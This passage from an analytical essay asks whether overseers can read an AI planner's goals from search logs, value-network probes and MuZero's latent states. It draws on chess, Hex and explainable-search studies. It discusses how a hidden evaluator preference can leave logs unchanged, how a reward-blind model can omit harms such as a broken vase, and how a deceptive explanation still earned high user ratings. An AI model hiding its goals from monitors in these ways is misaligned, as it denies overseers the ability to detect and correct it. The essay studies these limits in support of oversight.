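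Logs of language-model search look much the same. In *VisInteract* (2026), a system that turns a user's request into a chart, each node is one tool call and stores the action, its details (such as the text of a database query), the tool's output, the number of visits and the total reward passed back through the node.

Totals and averages don't show the individual leaf scores, but an engineer can often recover them. AlphaZero's network scores each unfinished position once, when the search first reaches it. Suppose a position has three visits and a total of 1.2, and the two positions below it have one visit each, with scores of 0.5 and 0.3, all counted from White's side. Subtracting those two scores from the total gives the position's own score, 0.4.

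The finished tree doesn't record the order of the simulations, the version of the network, or whether each score came from the rules or the network. All of these are easy to add. With them and any random numbers the program used, an engineer could rerun the search and get the same move.

A complete log also has to cover the final choice, which sometimes happens outside the tree. In *TreeIRL* (2025), a system for self-driving cars, the tree search only proposes a set of possible paths. A learned reward function then scores them to select the one that looks most like human driving. A log of the tree alone would list the possible paths but omit the scores used to choose between them.

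An engineer with a complete log can see which futures the program considered and how often it returned to each one. If a move scored badly, the engineer can look through the opponent's replies for the one that lowered its average. The engineer can also trace the difference between two moves' scores to particular leaves.

### Two moves and a hundred evaluations

Suppose a chess program has run 100 simulations and is choosing between two moves for White. It scores results and positions on AlphaZero's scale, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

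| Move | Finished games | Network scores | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 (5 wins, 2 losses), sum +3 | 63, sum +18 | +21 from 70 evaluations | 0.30 |
| B | 3 (2 wins, 1 loss), sum +1 | 27, sum +2 | +3 from 30 evaluations | 0.10 |

The program plays A, and the log partly explains why. Suppose 18 of B's 30 evaluations come after a single reply, a knight check, and add up to −3. The other 12 add up to +6, so B would have averaged 0.50 without the check. Anyone can see from the log, without understanding the network, that the knight check led the program to reject B.

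The search log doesn't show why the positions after the knight check scored badly, because most of those scores are bare numbers from the network. Only 10 of the 100 evaluations are based on rules.

Suppose engineers retrain the network, and the new version scores each of A's 63 unfinished positions 0.4 lower. With the tree held fixed, the sum of those scores falls by 25.2, from +18 to −7.2. A's total becomes −4.2 and its average −0.06, so B now has the better average. The rules of chess, the search code and the results of the ten finished games do not change.

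AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it would still play A from this frozen tree. In a live search, though, A's lower scores would cause the selection rule to send more simulations to B, and B would probably overtake A in visits too.

A much smaller change would have been enough. A leads by 0.20, and the network supplied nine tenths of its evaluations, so the lead disappears if the network's scores for A fall by a little over 0.22 each. In general,

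drop needed in each network score = lead / (1 − rule-grounded share)

where the rule-grounded share is the fraction of the leading move's evaluations that came from the rules. If 63 of A's 70 evaluations had been finished games and the averages had been the same, the drop needed would have been 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. That is the whole distance from a certain win to a certain loss, so no plausible error in A's network scores could have changed the decision. An engineer can do this calculation for any log that labels its leaf scores, and it picks out the decisions that depend most on the evaluator.

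### Different evaluators, identical logs

The log in this example contains the network's scores for 90 positions. A great many different evaluators would have given the same 90 scores.

Suppose two programs have the same policy prior and use the same random numbers, and both queens are still on the board in all 90 positions. One program's evaluator scores positions without queens sensibly. The other's is identical except that it adds 0.5 to White's score whenever both queens are gone, so that program will swap queens at nearly every opportunity.

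If we run the search once with each evaluator, the two give the first leaf the same score, so the selection rule leads both searches to the same second leaf. The scores match there too, and at every later leaf through the hundredth simulation. The two logs contain the same numbers, including the visit counts, and both programs play A, so no analysis of this search could tell the two programs apart.

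Hubinger and colleagues made the same argument about training data, which can fit several objectives at once. More logs help, because each one rules out every evaluator that would have scored any of its leaves differently. If a later search reaches positions without queens, the two logs will start to differ. But logs come from the kinds of situation the program has already met, and people worry most about the kinds it hasn't.

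The engineer can also query the evaluator directly by entering a position without queens and reading the score. This would expose the difference at once, but only if the engineer thought to try it. The log can help, since it shows which kinds of position the search has visited and so which still need checking.

### How the rule-grounded share changes during a task

In the opening of a chess game, almost none of the position values in the search come from the rules rather than the learned evaluator. If each position offers 30 moves, there are 810,000 ways to play the next two moves by each side, and AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. It searches promising lines more deeply, but the end of the game is usually dozens of moves away.

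Near the end of a game, the share can rise quickly because once the search finds a checkmate, that line gets a high score and the selection rule keeps sending simulations back to it. The share can therefore exaggerate how much the search has found. The five wins under move A, for example, could be one checkmate visited five times. A good log would count distinct finished positions as well as visits.

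Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, use a stricter measure. They built an agent that can explain its moves in a library of more than 1,400 games. For each move, the agent can track the worst and best results that the rules still allow. These bounds start at −1 and +1 and narrow as the search finds finished games.

In the game Breakthrough, the agent's chosen move had an average score of only 0.46 after 1,599 simulations, but the log marked it as a proven win in two turns. The win followed from the rules, so the average no longer mattered. In Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the bounds on the agent's chosen move were still −1 and +1 after 24,465 simulations.

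This agent estimates positions by simulating further play, without a network. In a search like AlphaZero's, the same bounds would show how much the network could have affected the choice. If the worst possible result for one move is at least as good as the best possible result for every other move, changing the evaluator cannot make a different move better.

Written checks can also determine part of a task's evaluation. In *VisInteract*, a chart scores zero if its code fails to run, the chart doesn't appear or the database query returns nothing. The user judges any chart that passes all three checks. The rules can therefore explain why the search rejected a broken chart, but not why it chose one working chart over another. A task with no written check has a rule-grounded share of zero throughout, and so does MuZero's search, even in chess.

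### Branches that never entered the tree

The learned parts still influence the search even when the rule-grounded share is very high, because they also help determine which branches the search tries.

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent for Tug of War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops. A player may have tens of thousands of possible purchases. A learned ranking keeps 20 for the agent and 10 for its opponent, then 5 and 3 on the following turn. The resulting tree has up to 3,000 leaves (20 × 10 × 5 × 3), and a learned value function scores each one.

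Even if the rules could score all 3,000 leaves perfectly, making every score in the log correct, the agent might still choose a bad move. It could lose to the reply that the ranking put eleventh, because that reply isn't in the tree.

AlphaZero's policy prior is less drastic because it doesn't remove any legal move, but a move with a very low prior may get no visits before time runs out. *M2-PALE* (Qian, Zhao and Miller, 2026) describes this as a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can miss a crucial move and fall into a trap. Its method adds a short search that examines every move, but this protects the program only as far ahead as that search looks.

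In a board game, an engineer can compare the log with the list of legal moves and see which ones the search never visited. The bounds also account for unvisited moves, because a search can't prove a win until it has dealt with every possible reply. Language-model search is harder to check because the model writes the candidate steps itself, and nobody has a list of the good steps it failed to write.

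### Explaining a search to people

A bus dispatcher can't be expected to read a tree with thousands of nodes, so researchers in explainable search try to turn the tree into something a dispatcher can use. They disagree about how much useful information the tree contains. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable AI* says that the tree "contains much of the reasoning" of the algorithm, whereas Kowalski and colleagues think that it yields fairly little information, most of it hard to put into readable form. Both can be right, since a tree contains all the comparisons that the search made but may contain no reasons for the scores it compared.

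*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) concerns a transport service that assigns each passenger's request to a vehicle. A dispatcher picks a question from a template, such as why the passenger didn't get the green vehicle. Answering that question requires a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen action with an alternative.

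The program translates the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "in every future, the vehicle arrives within the allowed time". The program checks the statement at the tree's nodes and reports where it fails. In one example, the answer is that the vehicle will probably make about four other stops first, with an expected delay of 19 to 27 minutes (23 on average), and that it misses the desired time in about 10% of cases. If the search has barely explored the alternative, the program extends the tree from that branch before answering.

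The team asked 82 people to rate these explanations against a map and against a picture of the search tree. The explanations were rated highest for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. The picture of the tree scored lower than the map on understanding and satisfaction, even though about 60% of the participants knew something about Monte Carlo tree search. Practice didn't noticeably improve participants' understanding of the picture.

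This explainer can give good reasons because the planner's reward is a written formula. The formula is a weighted sum of the share of requests served and the timing of pickups and drop-offs, so when the explainer tells a dispatcher about a 23-minute delay, it is reporting something the planner scores. If a trained network replaced the formula, the explainer could report the same delay from the same tree, but nobody would know whether the delay had affected the network's score.

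A year later, *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a language model so that users could ask questions in their own words. In a test on 620 prepared questions, answers from the language model Llama 3.1 scored 26% on an automatic measure of factual consistency without the paper's framework and 68% with it. Users can also ask how the planner works in general, and the system answers from a short knowledge base that describes the reward function. Someone could write that description because the reward was already in a human-readable form.

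Lu and colleagues replace the logic with a language model, which they give the saved tree and instructions. They test this on a game in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without slipping into a hole. When asked why the agent went left, the model answered that left had the highest average value, −0.733, against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. The answer compares the scores correctly but does not explain why the moves received them.

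The same answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The agent chose to move left, which the answer gives a risk of 58.4%, so moving down looks safer than the agent's choice by the first figure and more dangerous by the second. Lu and colleagues checked by hand whether each of 21 answers mentioned the key evidence, and 15 passed every check. An answer can mention the key evidence and still contradict itself. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users.

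To study an agent's behaviour over a longer span, Qian and colleagues recorded the moves from 100 games for each side in a small version of checkers, extracted the recurring patterns and had GPT-5 describe them. The explanations refer to the points for each move (7 for a capture and 7 for a new king), not to the chance of winning. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the criteria the short exhaustive search uses to pick its moves remain largely unexplained. They too plan to test the explanations on people later.

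The most direct attempt to explain a score appears in *VIDEE* (2025), a tool for planning the analysis of large collections of text. The tool draws the search tree as it grows, and users can point at a node's score to read an AI-generated explanation of it. These explanations could be useful, but a plausible one may not describe what produced the score. To find out, someone would have to change the feature the explanation mentions and see whether the score changes.

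### What people's ratings can miss

User studies often ask people whether they found an explanation useful, but there is some evidence that their answers are a poor test of whether the explanation is correct. *Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) surveyed 22 people, 18 of them AI experts, about a program that plays SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears groups of coloured blocks.

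People rated explanations that used statistics from the tree, such as a move's best score and number of visits, an average of 2.47 out of 5 for usefulness. They gave an average of 3.79 to explanations that described the board, for example by pointing out that a move would create a larger group of one colour. But the researchers had chosen these board features for their templates, so an explanation could mention a larger group that had little to do with why the move scored well.

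The researchers also included a deliberately deceptive explanation, which gave bad features as the reasons for the recommended move and good features as the reasons for rejecting another. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, almost a point more than the real statistics. They suspect that its length made it seem thorough and distracted people from checking it. The survey was small and had only one deceptive example, so we can't infer from it how often people would be fooled, but it does suggest that a high rating from users is weak evidence that they have understood the search.

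### Finding mistakes in the scores

Lam and colleagues set a more demanding task, in which three software developers and two designers of the Tug of War agent spent about four hours looking through its search trees for errors. The test is especially relevant because trained networks produced both the agent's predictions of future states and its leaf scores.

The group searched 13 games that the agent lost for decisions made just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped. In one tree, the agent predicted that its base would have almost no health left on turn 26, which should have meant that it had lost. The search continued to turn 27 anyway, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning a game that was already over. The search passed that score back up the tree, which improved the ranking of the move that led to it.

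In another tree, two nearly identical plans led to nearly identical states. The value function predicted that the agent would win by destroying the enemy's top base in one and its bottom base in the other. The group could see that this made no sense, but the log didn't show which small difference had changed the prediction.

They also found a base that regained health, which the game doesn't allow. The team wrote a script to look for this error elsewhere and found it shortly before the end in four of six lost games. So a log can lead to a general test, at least when somebody can state the rule the network broke.

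A structured procedure for reviewing an agent's decisions may help people find flaws in its reasoning. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested one in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). Participants who followed it found more of the agent's reasoning flaws than those who didn't, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

These results support the moderate view that knowing where the scores are helps engineers. A search tree gave the developers thousands of predictions to check, and some were clearly wrong. But the developers relied on their knowledge of the game and on states described in terms of troops and base health. They learned that the value function was wrong in particular positions, but they still couldn't say what it would reward in a position nobody had looked at.

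### How to measure what a log reveals

Engineers could measure this by running the same search program with several evaluators that differ in known ways, such as the one that favors queen trades. One group of volunteers would read the logs and predict how each evaluator would score new positions, including some quite unlike any in the logs. A second group would see only the program's moves, and a third could query the evaluator.

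If the people with logs did no better on the unfamiliar positions than the people who saw only moves, they would have learned little about the goal from the logs beyond what behaviour already shows. If they did much better, the optimists' case would be stronger than the two-evaluator example suggests, because trained evaluators, unlike invented ones, would be regular enough for people to generalize from a sample of their scores.

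Some studies already use parts of this design. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) judges explanations of driving partly by how well they help an evaluator predict a vehicle's goal and next action. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared template-based explanations with ones from a language model in a study of 131 people, who could earn a bonus of up to £5 depending on the quality of the plan they found. Both look at what people can do with an explanation as well as whether they like it.

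Engineers could run an easier test without volunteers. They could take thousands of logged decisions and calculate how far the network's scores would have to fall in each case before the program preferred another move. If the required fall is usually larger than the network's known errors, it matters less for that task that the evaluator is unreadable. If the required fall is usually smaller, an overseer will need to know much more about what the network has learned.

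## Whether a value network can be read: evidence from board games

AlphaZero's network passes each chess position through 20 layers. Every layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, and two small output sections turn the last layer's activations into the policy prior and the value v. An engineer can print all the activations, but more than 300,000 unlabelled numbers don't explain why a position scored 0.3.

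Chess players explain positions with concepts such as material (who has the more valuable pieces), mobility (whose pieces can move to more squares) and king safety. Researchers have looked for the same concepts inside the networks of game-playing programs. If a short list of these concepts accounted for v, the value network would be readable.

### How a linear probe works

The main tool for this is the linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether AlphaZero's network registers that a player can capture the opponent's queen. They write a short program that answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and run it on 100,000 positions from recorded games. They then put the same positions through the network and save the activations from one layer. The probe is a weighted sum of those activations,

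probe = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where each z is an activation. The researchers adjust the weights w and the constant b until the probe matches the program's answers as closely as it can. They leave the network itself unchanged. Finally, they test the probe on new positions.

When the concept is a quantity, such as a mobility score, they measure success with

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

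If the squared errors total 200 from guessing the average and 50 from using the probe, then r² is 0.75. It is 1 for a perfect probe and about 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

An elaborate probe could learn some chess itself and succeed with almost any network, so researchers keep the probe simple and penalize it for using many activations. They also fit probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. If the probe does well only on the trained network, training has made the concept easier to extract.

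A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the concept. A statistician could probably predict patients' incomes from their hospital records, which contain addresses and occupations, but that wouldn't show that doctors consider income when choosing a treatment. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept in ordinary games. If a probe fails, the network could still represent the concept in a form that a weighted sum of a few activations can't capture.

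To test whether the network uses information found in its activations, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes as expected. This is difficult because the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, and its output may then make no sense.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The most thorough study of this kind is McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They took 93 concepts from the hand-written evaluation of the chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves, on topics such as forks, pins and pawn structure. They fitted a probe for each concept at every layer of AlphaZero's network and at many points in training.

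AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but many of the probes worked well. After 64,000 training steps, the activations at layer 10 predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Other probes detected whether a player was in check or could capture the queen. One detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead.

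The probe scored poorly on some concepts at every layer, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. For others, such as threats, its score peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use the information in a later calculation and then drop it, or it may convert it into a form the probe can't detect. In either case, finding a concept in layer 5 doesn't show that v depends on it in any simple way.

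McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that the discrepancy comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish automatically searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

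Nobody had predicted this pattern. The researchers found it by listing the largest errors and looking for what they had in common, which is a promising way to discover what a description leaves out.

### A formula for the value score

Probes show which concepts people can extract from the activations. To find out what v rewards, McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and tried to predict v from the concepts, using the formula

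v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where each c is the value of a concept and the function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. They began with only the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

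Suppose the weight for a pawn is 0.2. A player who is a knight ahead then scores tanh(0.6), or about 0.54. If the same player is also two pawns behind, the total falls to 0.2 and the score to about 0.20. Anyone can do this calculation without the network, so the formula is readable. It makes the value network readable only to the extent that v follows it.

A second formula used six broader concepts from Stockfish: material, imbalance (which compares the mix of pieces on each side), mobility, king safety, space and threats. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, tracked the formula's weights over three training runs. Material and space were the first to have a detectable effect, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable effect until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially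 only from about 32,000. Imbalance had little effect throughout training.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who was part of the team, reached a similar conclusion about the order before he saw the other results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material, and that the version from 32,000 steps understood material well but underestimated attacks on its king. The version from 64,000 steps beat the 32,000-step version in 79 games out of 100 and lost one.

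This is the best evidence in the study that a description of a value network could predict a failure. Someone who saw that the weight for king safety was still growing at 32,000 steps could have guessed that this version would misjudge attacks. But no one made that prediction in advance, and it concerns a large weakness in a half-trained network, described with a concept every chess player knows.

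Neither version reports in its main text how closely the formulas matched v on the test positions. The r² above 0.75 measures how well the activations predict Stockfish's score, not how well the formulas match v. The weights show that v tends to rise with material, but material could account for most of v or only a fairly small part.

The weights also depend on which concepts the researchers included. If a formula for house prices includes the number of bathrooms but leaves out floor area, bathrooms will get a large weight because big houses tend to have more of them. In the same way, mobility could get part of its weight from an omitted concept that usually accompanies it.

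### What the formula can miss

The piece-count formula can't represent the 0.5 that the invented evaluator adds to White's score whenever both queens are gone. The formula uses the difference between the players' numbers of queens, which is 0 both when each player has a queen and when neither does. An overseer who relied on the formula would therefore not expect the program to keep swapping queens.

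The preference would still appear in the formula's errors, which would be unusually large in positions without queens. An engineer who listed the worst errors, as McGrath and colleagues did for the Stockfish probe, might notice it quickly, but only if the test positions included some without queens. McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from recorded human games, whereas a tree search also scores positions that arise from blunders and strange sacrifices. A formula that is accurate for sensible games could be badly wrong in some of those positions.

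The layers closest to v are the hardest to describe. Most probe scores stopped improving by about layer 10, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers. The later layers may select moves or compute features that those concepts don't cover.

To look for such features, they used non-negative matrix factorization, which needs no list of concepts. It describes the activations at each square of the board as a mixture of recurring patterns, in this case 36 per layer. Some of the patterns made sense, such as one in layer 3 that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

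Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. One trained network gave the Berlin defence, a knight move, a probability of 92.8%, and another gave it 5.5%. These figures come from the policy prior rather than v, but in each network both outputs use the same 20 layers. Knowing that a network rewards broad concepts such as material and king safety wouldn't reveal which reply it preferred.

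### Probes and behaviour in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play because a probe can't show whether a program uses a concept. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game where two players take turns filling cells until one connects two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces.

Lovering and colleagues chose nine concepts that people teach to new players. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell is one that a player can make dead. Players should leave both kinds of cell alone, so the researchers call them negative concepts.

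For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and fitted probes to the network's activations. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. A probe's score, called selectivity, is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones. If a probe is right 95% of the time on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones, its selectivity is 25 points.

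They also built 100 test boards for each concept. For a bridge, the opponent attacks and the program wins only if it makes the connecting reply. For a dead or captured cell, the program passes the test if it plays on without filling that cell.

By the end of training, the program could use all the positive concepts to win. It did worse on the negative concepts and made useless moves in about a quarter of the tests. The probes for the negative concepts were also weaker, so an overseer who saw only the probe results would have been right to suspect a problem.

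The same overseer would probably have raised some false alarms. Two concepts about ladders, which are forced sequences of moves along an edge of the board, also had low selectivity, although the program could use them. The researchers suggest that ladders are so easy to detect at the edge that the probe did well even on shuffled boards, leaving little difference to measure.

It is also debatable whether filling a dead cell is a failure. AlphaZero gets the same reward for an efficient win as for a slow one, so a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward if it still wins. A person who expected it to avoid dead cells because good players do would be attributing a human preference to it. An overseer could make the same mistake with any evaluator by finding a familiar concept in the network and assuming that it is as important there as it is to people.

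Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether failing to recognize a concept causes the program to misuse it. They also note that a simpler idea, interrupting a chain the opponent is about to complete, could explain the program's success on all the positive tests. They never probed the value output, so the study shows more about the shared layers and the program's play than about which positions v scores highly.

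The program began to pass the behavioural tests before the probe results improved, apparently because the search found good replies first and the network then learned them in training. At that stage, someone who inspected only the network would have underestimated what the whole system could do.

### Concepts that people didn't already have

These probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's search tree to look for concepts that were new to human players.

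For a given position, the tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and other lines that it rated lower. The researchers collected the network's activations at each step of a preferred line and a rejected one. They then looked for a list of weights d, with as few large entries as possible, such that

d · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ d · z(rejected line, step t) for every step t

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a tiny network has two activations. Along the preferred line they are (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and along the rejected line (1, 2) and then (1, 3). If d is (1, 0), it picks out the first activation, which is higher on the preferred line at both steps. Whatever that activation represents is a possible reason for the choice.

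An advantage of external tree search is that its log supplies pairs of better and worse plans, so nobody has to label positions by hand. Without a search, researchers would have to get the rejected plans from somewhere else.

To filter the candidate concepts, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test of whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

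The researchers then taught some of the concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

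This study comes closer to testing readability than asking people whether they liked an explanation, because the grandmasters had to predict what AlphaZero would do in positions they hadn't seen. All four improved, but the sample was small and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. After the lesson, the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's choices.

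They also learned from examples. The method produces no written description of a concept, and the researchers admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A person may learn to recognize a concept this way without being able to describe it, as a doctor may with a rash. That wouldn't help an overseer who has to explain to other people what an evaluator rewards, or rule out that it rewards something dangerous.

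One of the puzzles shows how far AlphaZero's choices can depart from the piece-count formula. In a line that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up a queen, worth 9, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. If material was level beforehand and a pawn's weight is 0.2, the formula scores the result at tanh(−0.6), or about −0.54 for White. AlphaZero would have played this line, so its network presumably rated the resulting positions much higher. The sacrifice works because White has provoked Black into a pawn move that weakens the king's defences. A formula that included king safety would do better, but it would still have to count that one pawn move for more than the lost material.

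The concepts also came from the last shared layer and a layer that produces the policy prior. They help explain why AlphaZero prefers certain plans, but they don't break v down into parts that add up to its score.

### Predicting a failure in advance

Board games are a favourable test for the optimistic view. Chess players have developed and named concepts over centuries, and Stockfish's programmers had already turned many of them into code, so McGrath and colleagues could test for more than 200 concepts automatically. Nobody has a comparable set of programs for detecting when a person is frightened or a kitchen is dangerous. McGrath and colleagues argue that finding human concepts in a network that never saw a human game makes it more likely that other networks contain them too. That is reasonable, but someone would still have to define those concepts well enough to look for them. Even in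 chess, the concepts tested left much of the network unexplained.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, gives two more reasons for caution. Probes can give inconsistent answers when researchers fit them to different sets of examples, and AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input designed to mislead a network. In Go, according to Lovering and colleagues, experts noticed from AlphaZero's play that it seemed unable to work out the full consequences of a ladder, although it was exceptionally strong overall. Researchers might have found this weakness earlier with a probe for ladders, but only if they had thought to build one.

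A convincing test would require researchers to predict a value network's mistakes before seeing them. Small Hex boards would suit this test because computers can solve them and identify the network's errors exactly. One team could study the network's activations and predict which kinds of position the network will misjudge. Another team could make its own predictions using only the scores the network gives to positions they enter. If the first team predicted serious errors that the second missed, including in positions unlike the training games, this would show that looking inside the network adds something to querying it.

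The volunteer test for search logs would also work here, with the first team's written description in place of the logs. If people given only the description could accurately predict v for a wide range of unfamiliar positions, and could say where the network would go wrong, the optimists would be right that the network is readable.

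## Whether plans made in a learned latent model can be read

Every node in AlphaZero's search tree is a chess position, so a person can look at the board even if they can't explain the position's score, whereas MuZero's nodes are lists of numbers. For a system like MuZero, Ivan Vendrov's hope that engineers could watch its plans and stop the dangerous ones depends on whether they can work out what those lists describe.

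### How MuZero imagines a game

Schrittwieser and colleagues built three neural networks for MuZero, including its latent dynamics model, or dynamics function. A representation function turns the recent history of the board or screen into a list of numbers, the latent state at the root of the tree. A prediction function gives each latent state a policy prior and a value. To look three moves ahead, the program calls the representation function once and the dynamics function three times, without going back to the board. Researchers call these repeated calls to the dynamics function unrolling.

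DeepMind trained the three functions together on games that MuZero had played. For each sampled position, the training program encodes the board, unrolls the model along the next five moves of the game, and compares the predictions at each step with the record. Training reduces the total

loss = sum over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the reward observed in the game. In board games, the value target is the final result. The policy target is the share of visits each move received in the original search. The last term discourages large weights θ.

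The training loss has no term that compares a latent state with the board, so the numbers in a latent state have no assigned meaning. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

The search code also does not enforce the game's rules inside the tree, so the network has to learn them in training. It learns not to propose illegal moves because the recorded games contain none. For moves after the end of a game, the training target stays at the final result, so the network should keep predicting that result however far the search continues.

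In chess, an engineer can see the positions in a plan without interpreting the unlabelled numbers, by playing out the moves logged for each branch. But this requires a rulebook or a simulator, and MuZero's learned model is most useful for tasks that have neither.

### What the model may leave out

MuZero's model has to be right only about things that affect its predictions. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues call such a model value equivalent in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), using a term from Grimm and colleagues (2020). If the model and the real environment start from the same state and follow the same actions, their total rewards should be equal.

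Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel, and the quickest route knocks over a vase. Breaking the vase does not affect the score, so a value-equivalent model could predict the same latent state whether the vase is standing or broken. Its value predictions would still be perfectly accurate, but an overseer could not learn about the vase with any tool for reading latent states, because those states would contain no information about it.

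A learned latent model can leave out much more about a house than about a chess position, where nearly every piece can affect the result. The omitted details may include things the designers forgot to put in the reward, and an overseer may care most about those.

Training permits these omissions but doesn't require them. De Vries and colleagues studied MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe the car's state completely. The researchers trained MuZero with latent states of four numbers, then mapped those states. The map preserved much of the true layout of positions and velocities, although they hadn't trained the network to reproduce it. Some parts were stretched and others squeezed, and states with high values lay far from states with low values even where the car's position and velocity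 were similar.

### Turning latent states back into pictures

To see what MuZero imagines, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it with a fourth network called a decoder, which takes a latent state and draws the corresponding board or screen. They added two terms to the loss:

total loss = MuZero's loss + λ₁ · (picture error) + λ₂ · (mismatch between unrolled and encoded states)

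The picture error measures how far the decoder's image is from the real board or screen. The mismatch term measures how far an unrolled latent state is from the one the representation function produces from the real screen at the same moment. The researchers used the mismatch term only for the video games.

They trained small versions of MuZero on five games, using two or three blocks of layers per network instead of DeepMind's 16. One of the games was Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row.

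| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Decoded pictures of familiar states | Effect of much larger searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9 board) | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo | Stones correct | Stronger play |
| Gomoku (15×15 board) | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo | Stones mostly correct | Stronger play |
| Breakout | 359 points | 383 points | Outlines correct, ball missing | Weaker play beyond thousands of simulations |
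| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 points | 3,733 points | Moving figures blurred | Weaker play beyond thousands of simulations |
| Pong | 19.7 points | 20.1 points | Ball visible but blurred | No change |

The decoder did worse on states from the start of training, which were unlike those the trained program usually encountered. It drew stones that weren't there and left out bricks, ghosts and balls.

Decoding also got worse as the program predicted further ahead. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded pictures stayed clear for several moves and had blurred by the twentieth, though the predicted game still followed the general course of the real one. In the video games, the pictures followed the real game when the model unrolled for five steps, the most it unrolls in training, but drifted away when it unrolled from the beginning.

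De Vries and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary MuZero. They computed the latent states for a successful MountainCar run in two ways, by encoding every real observation and by encoding only the first and unrolling the model from there. The two sequences described the same events but passed through completely different regions of the latent space, and this happened in repeated experiments. It can happen because the loss constrains only the predicted rewards, values and policies.

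Every node below the root of a search tree is an unrolled state, so a probe fitted to encoded observations may fail on the states that someone reading the tree needs to interpret. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* measured such a failure in LeWorldModel, the small planner that works from a goal image, using a network trained to estimate how many video frames separate two latent states. On one copy of the planner, the estimates were off by an average of 10.4 frames when both states were real and 18.0 when one was imagined. On a copy with a more accurate predictor, the average error rose only from 12.5 to 12.9 frames.

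### A search tree with impossible positions

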